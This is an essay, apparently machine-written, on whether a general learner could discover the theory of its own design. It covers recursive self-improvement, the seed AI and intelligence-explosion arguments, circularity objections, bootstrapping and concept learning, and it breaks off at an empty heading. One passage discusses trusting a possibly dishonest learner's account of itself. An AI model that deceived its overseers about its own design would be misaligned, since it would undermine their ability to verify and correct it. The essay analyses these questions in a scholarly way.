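# Can a general learner discover the theory required for its own construction?

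## The question and the argument behind it

A general learner is a system that can learn to do nearly any kind of intellectual work, including research. Since the early years of electronic computing, mathematicians and computer scientists have suggested that such a system could study the science of its own construction. It might find out why it works, design a better system, or both. Some people conclude that human researchers need not discover that science themselves, because the machine will do it for them. Others reply that this takes for granted the machine that the science is meant to explain.

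Large neural networks, the systems behind today's chatbots, make the question concrete. A neural network is a long calculation containing adjustable numbers (its weights), often billions of them. Engineers know how to set the weights so that the network does well on cases that were not in its training data, which researchers call generalising, but nobody has a full theory of why this works. For example, a network that sorts photographs may have enough weights to memorise its whole training set, even if someone shuffles the labels at random. A network trained on shuffled labels learns nothing useful for sorting new photographs, but the same network trained on the correct labels sorts them well. A theory that only counts weights predicts the same result in both cases, so it cannot explain the difference. Better partial theories exist, but none lets an engineer predict from a network's design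 how well it will generalise once trained.

Neural networks now write software and prove theorems. Could one of them find the missing theory and use it to design its successor, either a changed version of itself or a newly built system?

### Some terms

An algorithm is a finite list of exact steps that a person or machine can follow without using judgement. A universal machine can carry out any algorithm it receives as a program, and an ordinary computer is universal apart from its limited memory. Turing (1950) argued in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* that if some digital machine can think for itself, a universal computer with enough storage and speed can mimic it. Even Charles Babbage's Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer designed in the nineteenth century, could in principle have done so. A learner therefore needs no new kind of hardware to run its successor, though it may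 need much more storage and speed. But universality doesn't help the learner find its successor's program.

A neural network's architecture determines which numbers the network multiplies and adds, and in what order. The learning rule is the procedure that changes the weights after each batch of examples, usually by nudging every weight in the direction that would have made the error smaller. Training means running the learning rule over the data many times. A learner's own design is everything that makes it what it is, including the numerical methods, training data and hardware as well as the architecture and learning rule.

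Kolmogorov complexity is a way to measure how much information an object contains. It is the length of the shortest program that produces the object. In symbols, K(x) = min{length(p) : U(p) = x}, where x is the object written as a string of digits, U is a fixed universal machine and p is any program for it. Compare two programs, each of which prints a million digits:

- print "01" 500,000 times
- print "0111010010…" (a million coin flips, written out in full)

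The repeating string has a tiny complexity because the short program produces all of it. The coin flips almost certainly have a complexity close to a million bits, since for nearly all such strings, no program that produces the string is much shorter than the string itself. A trained network's weights may fill many disks, but if the training run is exactly repeatable, their complexity cannot be much more than the combined length of the training program, the data and any random numbers used. However, K does not account for running time, and someone can read a short program and still be unable to say why its output works.

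Recursive self-improvement is a process in which each improvement to a system also helps it find the next. In *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2015) describes the requirement as getting better at getting better. A system that buys more memory of the type it already has does not meet his requirement; it would have to engineer a faster type. The AI company Anthropic uses a looser definition, quoted in the Harvard Gazette's *Who knew self-improvement could be so terrifying?* (2026): an "AI system capable of fully autonomously designing and developing its own successor". A system could meet this definition and still produce a successor no better at design than itself, so meeting it does not guarantee a chain of improvements.

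The word "self" is also unclear. Eryk Salvaggio (2026) asks what it refers to in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, and Yampolskiy had already noticed that a program which replaces most of its own code has no obvious self left to improve. He suggested the term "source-code improvement" instead, but it fits neural networks badly because most of what a network has learned is in weights that no programmer wrote. Describing the improved system as a successor avoids having to identify a self.

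### Recipes, explanations and three claims

A recipe is enough knowledge to build a working system, whether or not anyone knows why it works. An explanation is a theory of why the recipe works, and predicts what changes to the recipe would do. Brewers had a recipe for beer thousands of years before anyone knew that yeast was alive. Microbiologists later supplied the explanation, and could then work out why some batches spoiled.

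The pioneers of machine learning expected to build machines by following procedures, without fully understanding how the results worked. Turing wrote that the teacher of a learning machine would often be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside", though still able to predict its behaviour to some extent. In *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, the statistician I. J. Good (1959) wrote that the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt wanted his perceptron, an early neural network, to sort shapes into classes without anyone first understanding what set the classes apart. In a 1960s passage quoted in the blog post *Stanislaw Lem foresaw how machine intelligence would develop*, the novelist Stanisław Lem suggested that people might build an "intelligence amplifier" as a black box, without knowing its inner design in detail.

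The distinction is a matter of degree, since some knowledge is more than a recipe but much less than an explanation. For example, an engineer who plots a network's error against its size can extend the curve to predict a larger network's error without knowing why the curve has that shape.

With this in hand, it is possible to separate three claims that people often run together:

- The self-understanding claim: an existing general learner could discover the explanation of its own design.
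- The improvement claim: an existing general learner could discover how to build a better one.
- The origin claim: the first general learner can be had without our finding its theory, because the learner will find it.

A learner can improve without understanding itself. It could try ten thousand variants of its learning rule and keep whichever scores best, with no theory of why that one works. Understanding itself might not help it improve either, since a correct theory might show that its design is already close to the best its hardware allows. The claims about self-improvement and self-understanding both concern a learner that already exists. The origin claim is about how the first learner comes to exist, so someone could accept the other two claims and still reject it.

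The confusion arises partly because "AI will design AI" is a fair summary of all three, and partly because writers on the subject shift between them. Yampolskiy writes that visionaries often anticipated self-improving software as "an easier pathway to creation of true artificial intelligence", which makes self-improvement a means of getting the first intelligent machine. LessWrong's wiki entry *Seed AI* describes a program that would probably start with "a minimal intelligence" and reach human level by rewriting its own code many times. A reader could easily conclude that the program would solve the hard part on its own.

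### The argument in premises

The reasoning behind the improvement claim is short:

1. A general learner can learn to do any intellectual work that people can do.
2. Designing general learners is intellectual work that people can do.
3. Therefore, a general learner can learn to design general learners.

The conclusion follows from the premises, and premise 1 is little more than a definition of "general learner". But premise 1 only describes what a general learner could do if one existed, so a claim about where the first one comes from needs separate support. Bootstrapping means using a weaker version of a thing to build a stronger one, and J. Storrs Hall (2007) reports in *Self-improving AI* that critics had come to call the hope of indefinite machine self-improvement "the bootstrap fallacy".

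Premise 2 also needs care. People have found recipes for powerful neural networks, which supports the premise more strongly the closer those networks come to being general learners. But the self-understanding claim requires replacing "designing general learners" with "explaining how general learners work". People have had much less success at this, because they have built the networks without fully explaining them. They may be able to explain them but not have finished doing so. Or the explanation may be too large or too messy for any person to find, in which case a learner that merely matched people would not find it either.

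A learner that can design another learner may still be unable to design a better one. The argument that it can requires the learner to surpass its makers. Suppose people, working at the limit of their ability, can build a machine M that is a better designer than they are. Then M can presumably design something people could not, and that might well be a machine better than M. This assumes that M's advantage over people is enough to make up for any added difficulty in the next improvement.

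Finally, the conclusion is about what a learner can learn to do. It leaves open how long this would take and how much computation and experiment it would need.

### From the child machine to the seed AI

Turing had a practical reason to want machines that learn. He guessed that a program able to carry on a typed conversation might need about a billion binary digits. He wrote about a thousand digits of program a day, so sixty people working at his rate would need about fifty years, even if they never had to discard any work. Turing proposed instead to write a program that simulates a child's mind and then to educate it. He hoped that a child's brain was like a new notebook, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets".

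In terms of Kolmogorov complexity, Turing was betting that the starting program is short and that most of the adult mind's information comes from teaching. A human experimenter would search for the starting program by teaching one child machine, seeing how well it learned, then trying another. He compared this to evolution, with the experimenter's judgement in place of natural selection, and expected it to be faster because an experimenter who traces the cause of a weakness can often think of a change to cure it. Elsewhere in the paper he said that a machine could help make up its own programs and predict the effect of changes to its own structure. So the 1950 paper already contains something like the improvement claim, but people still have to create the first machine.

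Good turned the idea into an argument. In his 1959 report he wrote that once a machine was "good enough", people could set it to designing a better one, and an "explosion" would follow. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) laid out a route. People would build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, then one with that of a baby at many times the expense, then "the baby Newton" for slightly more. They would educate this last machine, "teach it its own construction", and ask it to design a larger and more economical one. The makers already know how the machine works and tell it, so it does not discover this itself.

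The best-known version of the argument is in Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. People would still have to design the first one. In a less often quoted passage on the first page, Good wrote that to do so we need to understand more about the human brain, or human thought, or both. He did not demand a complete theory. He expected the machine to contain a vast artificial neural network, whose designers would find the right settings by "speculation, theory, and experiment".

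Eliezer Yudkowsky, who later became known for his writing on the dangers of AI, called the starting system a "seed AI". In a mailing-list message, Yudkowsky (1999) said he had invented the term, and defined it as an AI that understands its own source code and can rewrite both that code and its own architecture. It would redesign itself to be more intelligent, then use its new intelligence to do so again, until it reached the limits of its hardware or could build new infrastructure for itself. By 2001, when he wrote *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, this was his default scenario for the future. That work also lists the assumption that self-modifying systems without general intelligence could start an open-ended build-up of complexity. Yudkowsky included it as a conservative assumption for safety design, meaning a possibility to plan for even if nobody expects it, though out of context it sounds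 like the origin claim.

His considered view was close to the opposite. In *Levels of organization in general intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2007), a chapter written in 2002, he acknowledged a chicken-and-egg limit on using an AI's intelligence to help build that same AI. A seed AI can help only once it has some intelligence to apply. Until then the human programmers do nearly all the work, and he warned against counting on exponential growth from an unintelligent core. He saw recursive self-improvement as a consequence of having a seed AI, not an easy way to get one. He could not rule out reaching general intelligence from an unintelligent start in theory, because evolution had done so over a very long time. In 2006 he said that many of his opinions had changed since he wrote the chapter, though he still thought it a decent hypothesis about human intelligence.

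### Why understanding seemed to come first

These plans gave people the demanding task of developing a general theory of intelligence before they built the seed. Yudkowsky announced the draft of that chapter in *Singularity Institute releases 'Levels of Organization'* and presented it as his institute's attempt at the theory that everyone had been waiting for science to produce.

In *Why all the fuss about recursive self-improvement?* (2022), Nate Soares and Rob Bensinger explain why this looked sensible. Both worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, as Yudkowsky's organisation was later called. In 2003, they write, deep learning (training neural networks with many layers) did not work, and nothing else worked very well either. It was reasonable to guess that researchers would have to understand intelligence to make progress. The obvious next step would then be to build a small,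 clean AI and let it take over the hard work of improving itself.

Soares and Bensinger say that the institute talked so much about recursive self-improvement mainly to answer people who doubted that AI could far exceed human ability. A reader commenting below the essay disputes this, citing the institute's website from around 2006 as evidence that it actually intended to build a seed AI. The commenter seems to be right, but this hardly affects the point about 2003, because if the institute did intend to build a seed AI, it had even more reason to want a theory first.

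Then deep learning began to work without the theory. Soares and Bensinger describe two developments that Yudkowsky's picture didn't anticipate. People gained little understanding of intelligence, and they found fairly brute-force methods that produced a lot of it anyway. Soares and Bensinger say the big update of the preceding decade was that people might "fumble their way" to a powerful general system before it does much self-improvement.

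This makes half of the origin claim look much more plausible than it did in 2003. Perhaps we can build the first general learner without finding its theory, but only because a recipe was enough. People found the recipe through experiment and a great deal of computing power. No learner supplied the theory before it existed, so none of this supports the reason the origin claim gives after "because".

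Deep learning also made the self-understanding claim harder to establish. The makers of a seed AI on the 2003 plan would have known why it worked and could have explained this to it, just as Good meant to teach his machine about its own construction. The makers of a large neural network can give it its training code, data and weights, but they have no full explanation of why it works. Soares and Bensinger accept that the first general system might be so complex and badly organised that it masters some very hard technologies before it can understand itself, but they also think it plausible that such a system could study its own architecture and get a large boost early on.

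## Does the argument assume what it is meant to explain?

The circularity objection is that the origin claim assumes the capability whose origin it is supposed to explain. In premise form:

1. A learner cannot discover anything until it exists.
2. So by the time the first general learner discovers the theory of its own design, someone or something has already built it.
3. So that discovery cannot be what made it possible to build the learner.
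4. The origin claim offers that discovery as the reason we can have the first learner without finding its theory ourselves.
5. Therefore, the reason that the origin claim offers is no reason at all.

The argument is sound, and it does not depend on facts about neural networks or any other technology. But it applies only to the origin claim, because the other two start from a learner that already exists. Humans, for example, could not have been born without DNA, and they worked out its structure in 1953. This is not circular, because their parents did not need the theory to have children.

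Saying that an earlier machine will discover the theory is a coherent defense of the origin claim, but it raises the same question about the earlier machine. However long the chain of machines is, the first one must have come from somewhere else.

The objection shows only that the learner's later discoveries cannot explain how people could build the first learner without a theory. It leaves open whether they could. A much stronger objection adds the premise that nobody can build a general learner without first understanding how one works. If that is true, people must find the theory themselves before they can build the learner. The self-understanding claim might still be true, but it would be of little use, since the makers would already know the theory.

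### The case for theory first

The physicist David Deutsch holds something close to the stronger premise. He set out his view in the magazine essay *Creative Blocks* (abridged version published by the Oxford Martin School, 2012). He has no doubt that an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine with all the mental abilities of a person, is possible, because a program on an ordinary computer can emulate anything that physical objects do, given enough time and memory, and brains are physical objects. Yet he wrote that nobody in 2012 was any better at programming an AGI than Turing would have been.

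Deutsch thought researchers did not know what they were trying to program. He thinks people are set apart by their ability to create new explanations, which they do by guessing and then criticising their guesses. He takes this account from the philosopher Karl Popper. A programmer normally starts from a specification, a statement of which outputs count as correct for which inputs. It is hard to see how anyone could write one for a new explanation, because a person who could state the correct output would already have the explanation. Deutsch concluded that the whole problem was philosophical, and that building an AGI would first require progress in philosophy. *Beyond Reward and Punishment* (Deutsch, 2019) argues that researchers would therefore have to drop the machine learning technique of setting a testable objective and training a program to meet it.

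He also thought that the missing piece might be small, perhaps a single idea. People have the ability and apes lack it, so the information for it must lie in the relatively few differences between human and chimpanzee DNA. This limits the length of the missing piece, as a bound on Kolmogorov complexity would, but a short piece can still be very hard to find. The piece is also an addition to an ape's brain, which nobody in 2012 knew how to program either.

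Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who did much to popularise the term AGI, replied in *The Real Reasons We Don't Have AGI Yet* (2012). He agreed that AGI was possible but denied that the field was waiting for a philosophical breakthrough. He blamed weak computers, scarce funding, and the difficulty of combining many components into an intelligent system. Progress since then supports him on computers and funding, because it came with far more of both and without any agreement about Popper. It supports him less on components, because the most successful systems came from training one fairly uniform kind of network.

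Deutsch discussed AI with Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, on 24 September 2025, according to SlashGear's *OpenAI CEO Questions Whether This Is The Ultimate Test For True AGI*. Altman proposed a test in which a future language model, GPT-8, solves quantum gravity, the problem of reconciling gravity with quantum theory, and explains why it chose that problem and how it solved it. The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story* reports that Deutsch said this would be convincing evidence of general intelligence. But the makers of such a model would presumably have trained it to meet an objective, without a full theory of why it worked. If it could pass, then "theory first" is a forecast about what researchers will manage, which could turn out false, rather than a consequence of what general intelligence is.

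Nivel, Thórisson and colleagues (2013), in *Bounded Recursive Self-Improvement*, assume that no system can build itself completely from scratch, and they find that formal schemes for self-improvement specify little about the starting point. Their main example is the Gödel machine, which co-author Jürgen Schmidhuber invented. This proposed program rewrites itself when it can prove that the rewrite is worthwhile. It needs an initial solver to work on tasks while it looks for improvements, and nobody had explained how to design one general enough for non-trivial tasks. The part that searches for proofs is even harder to design, because its programmer must either supply very powerful axioms, which takes tremendous foresight, or accept a search that probably needs too much computation to be practical.

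Neither argument shows that the first learner is impossible. Deutsch's depends on the premise that theory must come first, and Nivel's team wanted to show that someone has to design the seed, and then tried to design one. A first learner could come about without circularity in at least four ways.

### A seed weaker than its product

The objection is most damaging if the designing machine and the machine it designs must be equally capable. Programmers solved a similar puzzle about compilers in the 1950s. A compiler is a program that translates source code, which people can read and write, into the machine code that a processor runs. Programmers often write the compiler for a language in that language. This looks impossible because the compiler cannot run until something has translated its source code.

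Suppose a programmer wants to do this for a new language, L:

1. She writes a crude compiler, A, directly in machine code. It handles only a small part of L and produces slow programs, but it works.
2. Using only that small part of L, she writes the source code of a compiler for the whole language, with better methods for producing fast programs.
3. A translates this source code. The result, B, is a compiler for all of L. B itself runs slowly, because A translated it.
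4. B translates the same source code again. The result, C, does exactly what B does, but faster. The compiler has now compiled itself.
5. C translates the source code once more and produces an exact copy of C.

This process isn't circular, because every translation uses a compiler that already exists. A is much weaker than C, and the programmer can discard it once C works. But repeating the process won't improve the compiler further, because B and C follow the same translation rules and so produce the same output from the same source. A better compiler requires someone to write better source code. All the new ideas came from the programmer, who used A only to put them into practice.

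The developers of Guix, a free operating system, have made the seed extremely small. *The Full-Source Bootstrap* reports that they could build more than 22,000 software packages starting from a program of 357 bytes, about as much data as a few sentences of text. The program, hex0, turns typed digits into machine code, and the Guix documentation explains how it can build itself from a readable listing. Hex0 then builds a slightly more capable tool, which helps to build another, until the chain reaches a compiler for C, the language in which much of the remaining system is written. People supply source code at every stage, and nearly all of the information in the finished system comes from that code rather than from the 357 bytes.

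A seed that learns would have to get its information from data or experience instead. Nivel and colleagues built a modest example called S1. They gave it a few goals, a small vocabulary of concepts and a few initial models of how actions lead to results. S1 then watched two people hold a simulated interview in which one asked the other to move objects. After about two and a half minutes, it could take either role without error. In a harder version, the people discussed recycling with a vocabulary of 100 words. S1 received no grammar, watched for about 20 hours, and again made no mistakes that the team could find.

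Unlike the compiler, S1 ended up with a good deal of knowledge that nobody had written into it. However, its designers had fixed the architecture and supplied ready-made components such as speech recognition. S1 learned to conduct an interview but not to build better learners, and the team wrote that the work was too recent to show whether the method would scale. So the example supports the idea that a seed can be much simpler than the system that grows from it, but it provides little evidence about how simple the seed of a general learner could be.

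### People as the first learner

One kind of general learner already exists, and it came about without anyone having a theory of it. If people design the first machine that can do research, the chain has an ordinary beginning, but they then do some of the work that, under the origin claim, they should not have to do. They need at least a recipe for the machine, even if they can leave it to the machine to explain why the recipe works.

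The handover can be gradual. Researchers can give a weak AI system the parts of the job that it can do, build a better one with its help, and give that one a little more. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) describes how far this had gone in mathematics and physics. In ten days of November 2026, AI systems helped produce several major results, including a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about prime numbers. Human researchers still set the agenda, supplied the initial strategies and had to make sense of what came back. The circularity objection has no grip on an arrangement like this, because it applies only to a machine that is supposed to do the whole job from the start. (Choosing the problem is also part of the test that Deutsch accepted, so systems working in this way would not yet pass it.)

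If Deutsch is right, people could in principle find any theory of general learning that a machine could. He argues that the brain is a universal computer, so it can think anything that an AGI can, limited only by speed and memory, and he expects technology to remove those limits too. But we would still need the machine in practice if it could find the theory in a month and people would take ten thousand years.

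### Search without a theory

Natural selection, which involves no theory of intelligence, produced brains that can do science. This refutes the claim that only someone who understands general learners can produce one. It does not show that people could repeat the process with the resources available to them. *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2012) examines how much computation that might take and how far evolution's success depended on luck.

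For the cost, they imagine simulating all the nervous systems in evolutionary history. The world holds about 10¹⁹ insects. Giving each of them as many neurons as a fruit fly, about 10⁵, makes 10²⁴ neurons, and they add a factor of ten for all other animals. A very simple model of one neuron takes about 1,000 operations per second. To run a billion years of evolution in one year, the simulation must also go a billion times faster than life:

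10²⁵ neurons × 10³ operations per second × 10⁹ = 10³⁷ operations per second

Shulman and Bostrom give a range from 10³¹ to 10⁴⁴ FLOPS, depending on how detailed the neurons need to be. (The inputs they list seem to give a low end nearer 10³⁴.) The fastest supercomputer of the time reached 10¹⁶. At the rate of progress they cite, a factor of ten every 6.7 years, another century would bring that to about 10³¹, the bottom of the range.

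A human engineer could do the search much more efficiently than evolution did. Much of natural selection acted on traits unrelated to intelligence, as in the endless contest between parasites and immune systems, and evolution keeps producing mutations that have always been lethal. An engineer could also test candidates on abstract problems without simulating a whole life in a realistic world. Shulman and Bostrom think that such improvements could reduce the computation needed by 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude, and that nobody has a good basis for choosing between these numbers. The search looks feasible with a reduction of 25 orders of magnitude but hopeless with 5. Researchers have used blind search to find learning rules, as in Google's AutoML-Zero, but that is a far smaller task than evolving a general learner.

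We may learn very little about how hard it is for intelligence to evolve from the fact that we evolved, because we could have been lucky. Suppose intelligence evolves on only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ planets with life. The inhabitants of that planet would still find that evolution had produced them, just as they would if intelligence were common. This is an observer selection effect, because only the planets where intelligence evolved contain anyone to notice.

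Philosophers disagree about how to reason in this situation. Shulman and Bostrom explain the two leading approaches with a coin toss. God tosses a fair coin and creates ten people if it lands heads, or a thousand if it lands tails, each in a numbered room. You find that you are in one of the first ten rooms and have to work out how likely it is that the coin landed heads.

- Under the self-sampling assumption (SSA), you reason as if you were a random draw from everyone who exists. On heads, all the people are in the first ten rooms. On tails, only one in a hundred is. So the probability of heads is 100/101.
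- The self-indication assumption (SIA) adds that your existence is itself evidence for hypotheses with more people in them. This makes tails a hundred times as likely as heads before you see your room number. The room number then cancels that advantage, and the probability of heads is 1/2.

SIA strongly favours the hypothesis that intelligence evolves easily, because a universe where it does contains many more observers like us. In the example above, the factor is about 10¹⁰⁰⁰, which no realistic biological evidence could outweigh. Shulman and Bostrom note that some people will object to drawing such a strong conclusion about biology from almost no biological evidence. Under SSA, the fact that we evolved is not evidence either way, so we have to look for facts that our existence did not guarantee.

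Clever animals evolved several times. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a tiny wormlike creature that lived at least 560 million years ago and had a very primitive nervous system. Octopuses later evolved memory and tool use, and so did crows and elephants on their own branches. Our existence required these abilities only on our own line of descent, so finding them on others suggests that they are not extraordinarily hard to evolve from a simple nervous system. However, the nervous system itself might have been a stroke of luck, and so might the step from a clever animal to one that does science, which has happened only once.

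The other fact is that human beings appeared about four-fifths of the way through the Earth's habitable period. A step in evolution is hard if it would normally take longer than the whole period for which a planet can support life. The chance of completing n hard steps by time t is roughly proportional to tⁿ, so among planets that complete all of them within their habitable period T, the fraction that have finished by time t is about (t/T)ⁿ. With seven hard steps, about 21% of these planets (0.8⁷) would have finished as early as the Earth did, and with a hundred, almost none would. There were therefore probably few hard steps, and it is unlikely that more than one fell in the six million years since our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees. But the timing doesn't limit how hard each step was, and even a single one could be hard enough to make intelligence extremely rare.

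Shulman and Bostrom conclude that the evolutionary argument gets strong support from SIA and perhaps moderate support from SSA. That seems right, and it matters a great deal to anyone planning to evolve a general learner on a computer. It matters much less to the circularity objection, because evolution produced us without a theory even if it needed extreme luck to do so.

Deutsch accepts that the evolution of our ancestors is the only known case of thought beginning. He objects to repeating it because the experiment would cause vast suffering, which is a serious reason not to try it but doesn't suggest that it would fail. His own account of evolution also seems to count against putting theory first. He argues that human brains evolved because it was useful to preserve cultural knowledge, and that the ability to innovate brought almost no benefit at the time. If so, selection for preserving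 culture produced the capacity to innovate. Deutsch could reply that, unlike training, natural selection never imposed a fixed test of correct behaviour. But evolution at least shows that a process can produce creativity without anyone specifying what creativity is.

### Building before understanding

People also build things by methods between blind search and applying a theory. Thomas Newcomen's steam engine was pumping water out of mines by 1712, and James Watt patented his much more efficient design in 1769. Sadi Carnot published the first real theory of how much work an engine can get from heat in 1824, and physicists put thermodynamics into something like its modern form around 1850. By then, engineers had been improving their engines for well over a century by trying things and measuring the results.

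People built working heat engines before Carnot explained them, but his theory then helped in designing a better one. It implies that no heat engine can turn more than a fraction 1 − T_cold/T_hot of its heat into work, where T_cold is the temperature of its surroundings and T_hot is the temperature of its heat source, both measured from absolute zero. No arrangement of pistons can beat this limit, but a hotter source can raise it. Rudolf Diesel started from Carnot's theory when he designed his engine in the 1890s.

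Trained neural networks have followed the first part of this pattern, and there is still no full theory of how they generalise. But not every technology can come before its theory. The physicists who built the atomic bomb needed to know about nuclear fission and critical mass. Below the critical mass there is no explosion, so someone experimenting without the theory would have had no small explosions to learn from. A bad steam engine, by contrast, still pumps some water, and its owner can see whether a change makes it pump more.

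Deutsch and the people who build neural networks perhaps disagree mainly about whether general intelligence can be reached by gradual improvement. Deutsch argued in a 2012 essay that it is different in kind from everything else programs do, so a better chatbot is no closer to it. On that view, general intelligence is like the atomic bomb, which required the right theory first. Engineers have treated it more like the steam engine, making their networks larger and keeping the changes that help, and they have got much further than the essay would lead one to expect. Some part of general intelligence may still show no sign of progress until someone has the right idea.

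The origin claim can therefore avoid circularity if the cause it gives is human tinkering and the learner discovers the theory only afterwards. It is uncertain whether tinkering can produce such a learner. Unlike the steam engines Carnot studied, which could not help him write his book, a general learner might help develop the theory of general learning.

### Where a circle remains

A circle remains if people need the theory to trust the learner. Suppose nobody knows whether a powerful learner is honest, and its makers ask it for a theory of its own design that would settle the question. If they cannot judge the theory for themselves, they can accept it only by trusting the learner, which is what the theory was supposed to justify. The developers of Guix, an operating system, faced a small version of this problem. Such systems usually start from about 250 megabytes of ready-made programs,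 which people take on trust because inspecting them is next to impossible. The Guix developers reduced this starting material until a person could read it, but nobody knows how to do that with a large neural network. If another network does the inspecting, people may just have to trust that one instead. Mario Krenn, a physicist quoted in 72news.ru's *Физик описал антиутопию будущего науки из-за ИИ* (2026), expects computers to produce solutions in physics that physicists can no longer understand, and calls this absolutely unacceptable. He hopes for tools that break the solutions into manageable pieces, but those tools may well be neural networks too.

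The usual reply is that checking an answer can be much easier than finding it. Finding the two large primes behind a product can be very hard, but anyone can check a proposed pair by multiplying them, even if it comes from a dishonest source. VentureBeat reports a machine-verified proof of the Riemann hypothesis, so mathematicians did not have to trust the AI that helped find it. People can also learn to follow more of what a machine knows. 72news.ru describes how Been Kim, a researcher at Google DeepMind, taught grandmasters ideas from the chess program AlphaZero that were new to human players, and the grandmasters then solved more puzzles correctly. Kim warns that chess puzzles have no obvious counterpart in science. A theory of trustworthiness is harder to check than a chess move or a proof because, besides being validly derived, it must rest on assumptions that are true of the actual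 machine and define "trustworthy" as people meant it. The argument is still circular to the extent that people must trust the learner on either point.

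## Can a learner go beyond the ideas and information it was given?

The circularity objection does not apply to a learner that already exists, but such a learner might still be unable to get far beyond its starting point. Some philosophers argue that nobody can learn an idea that they could not already express. Information theory provides a separate argument that a program with no outside input cannot produce anything much more complex than itself. If either limit were strict enough, people would have to build the theory of general learning into the seed (the starting system) before the seed could discover it.

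### Fodor's argument about concepts

The philosopher Jerry Fodor gave the argument about ideas its best-known form in his 1975 book *The Language of Thought*. He was writing about people, but his reasoning applies to any learner. Suppose a teacher shows you a pile of cards and calls some of them "blick". After a few dozen cards you realise that a card is blick if it is red or striped. Fodor's argument concerns what you must have had in your head already:

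1. To learn a concept, you form a hypothesis about which things it covers and test it on examples.
2. You can test a hypothesis only if you can represent it in your own thoughts.
3. If you can represent the hypothesis that the blick cards are the red or striped ones, you already have the concept of being red or striped.
4. So you had the concept before you learned it.
5. But learning a concept means getting one that you did not have before.
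6. Therefore, nobody can learn a concept by testing hypotheses.

On this view, you have learned a new word but not a new concept. In *Don't Trust Fodor's Guide in Monte Carlo*, Deigan (2021) calls the argument "Fodor's Circle". Lecture notes for the University of Warwick's *Carey and Quinian bootstrapping* (2016) add the premise that learning could only be hypothesis testing. It follows that nobody ever learns a new concept.

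Fodor also put his conclusion in terms of expressive power, the range of things a language can express. According to another set of University of Warwick notes, he denied that a person could ever learn a language that can express more than the languages they already know.

It is hard to dispute that a learner that draws general conclusions from examples needs a range of possible conclusions to choose from. The blog post *Fodor on concepts* (2013) sums this up as "no induction without a hypothesis space". A program that can only fit straight lines to data will never discover that planets move in ellipses, however many observations it gets. If a machine's starting language could not express the theory of general learning, more data would not help the machine discover it.

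### Languages that can express any program

Unlike the line-fitting program, a general learner that writes its hypotheses as programs for a universal machine can express every hypothesis whose predictions a computer could work out. The language for these programs needs only a few basic instructions. Fodor could accept this, because the learner has all its expressive power from the start.

The difficulty is then to find the right program. There are 2ⁿ strings of n bits, so a theory 100 bits long, which is only about twelve characters of ordinary text, is one of about 10³⁰ candidates. A learner that tested a billion candidates per second would need about 40 trillion years to try them all.

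New concepts can make this search much shorter. Suppose the 100-bit theory uses the same 40-bit idea twice and needs 20 bits for everything else. If that idea also helped with an easier problem, a learner testing a billion candidates per second could find it there in about 20 minutes and give it a 5-bit name. The theory would then take only 30 bits, and the learner could try every 30-bit program in about a second. The name doesn't let the language express anything new, but it makes a hopeless search easy. If the idea were useless without the rest of the theory, the learner would have no reason to keep it.

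People often make a less careful version of Fodor's argument about computers. The forum post *AI is not enough* argues that a program follows fixed rules, so it can only derive the consequences of axioms it already has. It could never invent the axioms of arithmetic, for example, because nothing simpler implies them. A reader replied that a computer with 64-bit circuits can still work with much longer numbers by combining many small operations, and that fixed rules can produce new axioms in a similar way. The reader is right, because a program can write down the axioms of arithmetic among many other candidates and identify them as useful without deriving them from anything.

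Deigan rejects the circle itself because he thinks Fodor assumed that anyone who does something must have been able to do it. A beginner at darts can hit the bullseye by luck, without having the ability to hit bullseyes. Similarly, a learner that forms its hypotheses partly at random might form one that contains a new concept. If the hypothesis passes its tests, the learner can keep the concept and use it whenever needed. This reply suits machines well, since random generation is easy to program, but chance alone is unlikely to find the right hypothesis among 10³⁰ candidates.

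### How children learn to count

The psychologist Susan Carey (2011), in *Precis of the origin of concepts*, argues that children do build systems of concepts more powerful than the ones they started with. Her main example is the whole numbers:

1. A two-year-old learns to recite "one, two, three, four, five" like a nursery rhyme. The words have an order but no meaning yet.
2. The child can also keep track of three or four objects at once without counting them, but not of seven.
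3. Over a year or more, the child learns what "one" means, then "two", then "three". A child who has got as far as "two" will hand over two toys when asked for two, and a random handful when asked for five.
4. The child notices that going to the next word in the list goes with adding one object, and applies this to the rest of the list. "Seven" now means exactly one more than "six".

Carey calls this Quinian bootstrapping, after the philosopher W. V. Quine. The memorised words act as placeholders, and the child fills in their meanings later.

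The philosopher Georges Rey, who defends Fodor's view, objects that the last step is just another hypothesis, which the child must already have been able to express. What the child knows about "one", "two" and "three" fits many rules. For instance, each word might mean one more object than the word before until "ten", after which the next word means one object again. A child who settles on the ordinary rule must be able to represent it and must favour it over the odd one. *Could preschoolers learn to reason deductively?*, published by Cognition and Culture, describes a similar challenge, which is that it is unclear how the child interprets the placeholders if the finished concept is entirely new.

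In *On Learning New Primitives in the Language of Thought*, Carey (2014) argues against Rey that learners can create new basic symbols, not just combine the ones they already have. She argues that these new symbols cannot be defined in terms of the old ones, and that creating them increases the learner's expressive power.

The two sides' disagreement may not matter much for machines. Everything a neural network can come to represent corresponds to some setting of its weights, and that setting was possible before training began, so Rey could say that the network had the expressive power all along. But nothing in the untrained network represented the number seven, so Carey could say that training created something new. In either case, whether a learner will reach a theory of its own design depends on how long the search takes, and we would not learn that by settling the question of expressive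 power.

### Can training lead to a new theory?

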